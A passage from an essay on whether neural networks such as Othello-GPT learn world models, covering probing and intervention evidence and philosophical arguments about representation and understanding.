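| Emergent | A simple function can't get the board from the output | Different boards can have the same legal moves |
| Causal | Changing the encoded board changes some aspect of the output as expected | Edits produce the moves that are legal on the new board |

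For language models, the hardest condition to establish is that the world model was learned. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography and social relations. A linear probe that finds this structure in a language model may therefore be detecting something that was already in the data. They conclude that more work is needed to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's maps were learned.

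The definition covers less than many people mean by a world model. It requires the network to represent the current state, but not to predict the results of actions. It also allows for a "local" world model, which works only in some contexts. The researchers who proposed the definition suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. They think asking whether a network "understands" its input is likely to cause misunderstandings, but that experiments can answer their narrower question.

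Philosophers often use similar conditions for representation. Millière and Buckner list three: an activity pattern must carry information about something, it must influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it must be able to misrepresent. Probes and interventions on Othello-GPT address the first two. The errors of its heuristics are evidence against a tidy algorithm, but they help with the third condition. When neuron L1N421 pushes the network's record of a disc towards "yours" although the disc is "mine", that record can be wrong, at least until later layers correct it.

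### From representing a state to understanding it

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) accept for the sake of argument that a network has a world model, meaning that it tracks states and how they change, but deny that this is sufficient for human-level understanding. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

Their first example, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes. Each domino stands up again after it falls, so signals can travel through the network repeatedly. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. A particular row of dominoes falls if the computer finds a divisor, but that row stays standing because 641 is prime.

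Someone who tracked every domino could correctly explain that the row stayed up because no neighbouring domino fell, but the informative explanation is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi argue that no amount of tracking dominoes will reveal this. Similarly, a disc in a corner of an Othello board can never change colour, because no line has squares on both sides of a corner. A player who knows this understands something that even an accurate list of what is on the 64 squares doesn't include.

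Their second example is the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. A famous one-sentence proof by the mathematician Don Zagier shows that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For a prime *p*, it considers all sets of positive whole numbers *x*, *y*, *z* for which

*x*² + 4*yz* = *p*

For *p* = 13, the solutions are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The proof first uses a pairing to show that the number of solutions is always odd. Swapping *y* and *z* also pairs up solutions, such as the first two here. Since the total is odd, at least one solution must be its own partner, with *y* = *z*. Here that is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

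A patient reader can check each step of Zagier's proof without seeing why he chose this equation or this pairing. A program such as Lean can check proofs too. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model of a proof, which tracks each statement and whether it follows from the previous ones, would allow only this kind of checking. It would not contain the key idea or the reason the steps come in that order.

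Their last example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they argue that a person who can picture the jumps doesn't understand the theory without also knowing that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

One reply is that a world model could include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any idea can count as a state, no evidence could show that a world model falls short of understanding. This is a fair objection to adding states after the fact, but it is weaker against a specific prediction about a particular network. Suppose researchers trained a network to predict which dominoes fall. They could test whether its activity represents primality separately from the number of dominoes, and whether changing that representation changes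 the predicted outcome. The network could easily fail these tests, so the claim that its world model includes primality could be refuted.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think evidence of this kind can support claims about understanding. They treat understanding something as grasping how its parts are connected, and distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it connects things into facts and keeps track of changes, and principled understanding if it finds a compact rule behind many facts.

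Beckmann and Queloz illustrate conceptual understanding with a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers made the feature ten times as active as its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Othello-GPT's board representation is a good candidate for what they call state-of-the-world understanding, because it changes with each move. Evidence that Othello-GPT relies on a bag of heuristics makes it hard to claim that it has a principled understanding of how captures work. Beckmann and Queloz expect models to mix understanding with heuristics, and recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a given task instead of whether it understands in general.

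*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) follows the philosopher Robert Brandom in holding that meaning comes from a social practice of giving and assessing reasons, and that no representation, however detailed, can supply meaning without such a practice. On this view, a better probe or a cleaner edit could never show that Othello-GPT understands anything.

The paper also argues that nothing inside such a system determines which of its simplifications are correct, so humans have to decide. Beckmann and Queloz cite an opposing argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who hold that training selects internal states for what they do, which gives them a function they can fail to perform. In Othello-GPT, a wrong value for square D5 tends to make predictions worse, and training changes the weights to reduce those errors, although nobody labels D5. That gives some basis for calling the value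 wrong. Whether it is enough for the value to have meaning depends on one's theory of meaning, which no experiment on the network will settle.

Even on a generous theory, representing the board is only part of what people usually associate with a mind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether a system has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. The synthetic model represents the board, but it learned from random games, so its training did not favor winning moves over losing ones.

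### Using a map and making one

In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) grants that a representation has real content and that the system uses it to reason, then asks which further abilities this gives us reason to expect.

Two systems could have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about. Each system then receives reports about a new environment with the same six places but different paths. The reports state whether a path connects each of the 15 pairs of places. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps the old one. Their answers about the original map are identical, so no number of questions about it could have revealed this difference.

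Wu argues that the interventions on Othello-GPT support the claim that it represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. They don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples, choose informative moves to try, or remember what it had learned. Training produced the ability to represent the board, but training is a separate process that stops once the network is finished. Wu finds no fallacy in Ng's letter, because Ng never claimed these further abilities. But readers may assume them when they hear that a network "understands the world".

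Comparing Othello-GPT to a map slightly understates what it does, because it constructs a new board for each game, though always under the rules it learned in training. The experiments with random labels and new Othello tasks come closer to addressing Wu's question because they test what a network learns from new examples, but they also keep the rules of the game fixed.

Wu also distinguishes between learning from a description and learning from examples. A language model that reads the rules of a new game and then plays it well has learned something new, but someone else found the rules. To test whether the model can find them itself, researchers would have to give it only records of play.

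### What one counterexample can prove

The best argument for Othello-GPT's importance requires none of the three steps. Some critics held that a system trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can never learn more than surface statistics. This claim covers every such system, so one exception refutes it. The synthetic model is an exception because its activity reflects captures that the move list doesn't include, and its predictions follow the encoded board even when researchers change that board to an impossible position. The argument holds even though the network is small and Othello is simple.

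The argument does not refute weaker forms of scepticism. Someone can accept that sequence prediction sometimes produces a world model and still think that language models mostly rely on heuristics. One exception is almost no evidence of how common exceptions are, particularly when researchers chose the task because its state was easy to define and essential for good predictions. The argument also does not refute Bender and Koller's view of meaning, because they define meaning by what speakers intend to communicate and an Othello board has no speaker.

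A reader commenting on *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* questions whether Othello-GPT is an exception at all. Every list of moves leads to exactly one board, so the reader asks why the board doesn't count as just another statistical property of the moves. It does in a broad sense, but in that sense so does every fact that anyone can calculate from data, and the claim that networks learn "only statistics" then rules nothing out. Gupta and Pruthi find the same fault in a world model that can include any state. The dispute is meaningful only if "surface statistics" excludes something, such as the effect of a capture on D5.

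### Who changed position

Opinion was divided when the first Othello-GPT paper appeared. Mitchell cites a 2022 survey in which researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Mitchell says the original paper did not impress her, because a nonlinear probe might have worked out the board itself. Nanda's linear probes made her reconsider, and she remained impressed after failing to disprove the result. The report on the bag of heuristics then made her doubt that the network's model was abstract enough to resemble a person's. By February 2025, she accepted some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow tasks, but found no strong evidence yet of abstract ones in large language models. Her discussion predates most of the detailed tracing of computations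 in commercial models.

Some of the original Othello-GPT researchers also qualified their published position. Li's 2023 essay presented a "deeply satisfying picture" in which the network and a human-readable model of the game share the same intermediate board, and the later layers choose moves from that board alone. In their 2025 paper, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg still hold that Othello-GPT has a world model, but accept that it also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics". They cite experiments by Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. that showed signs of shortcuts late in the game.
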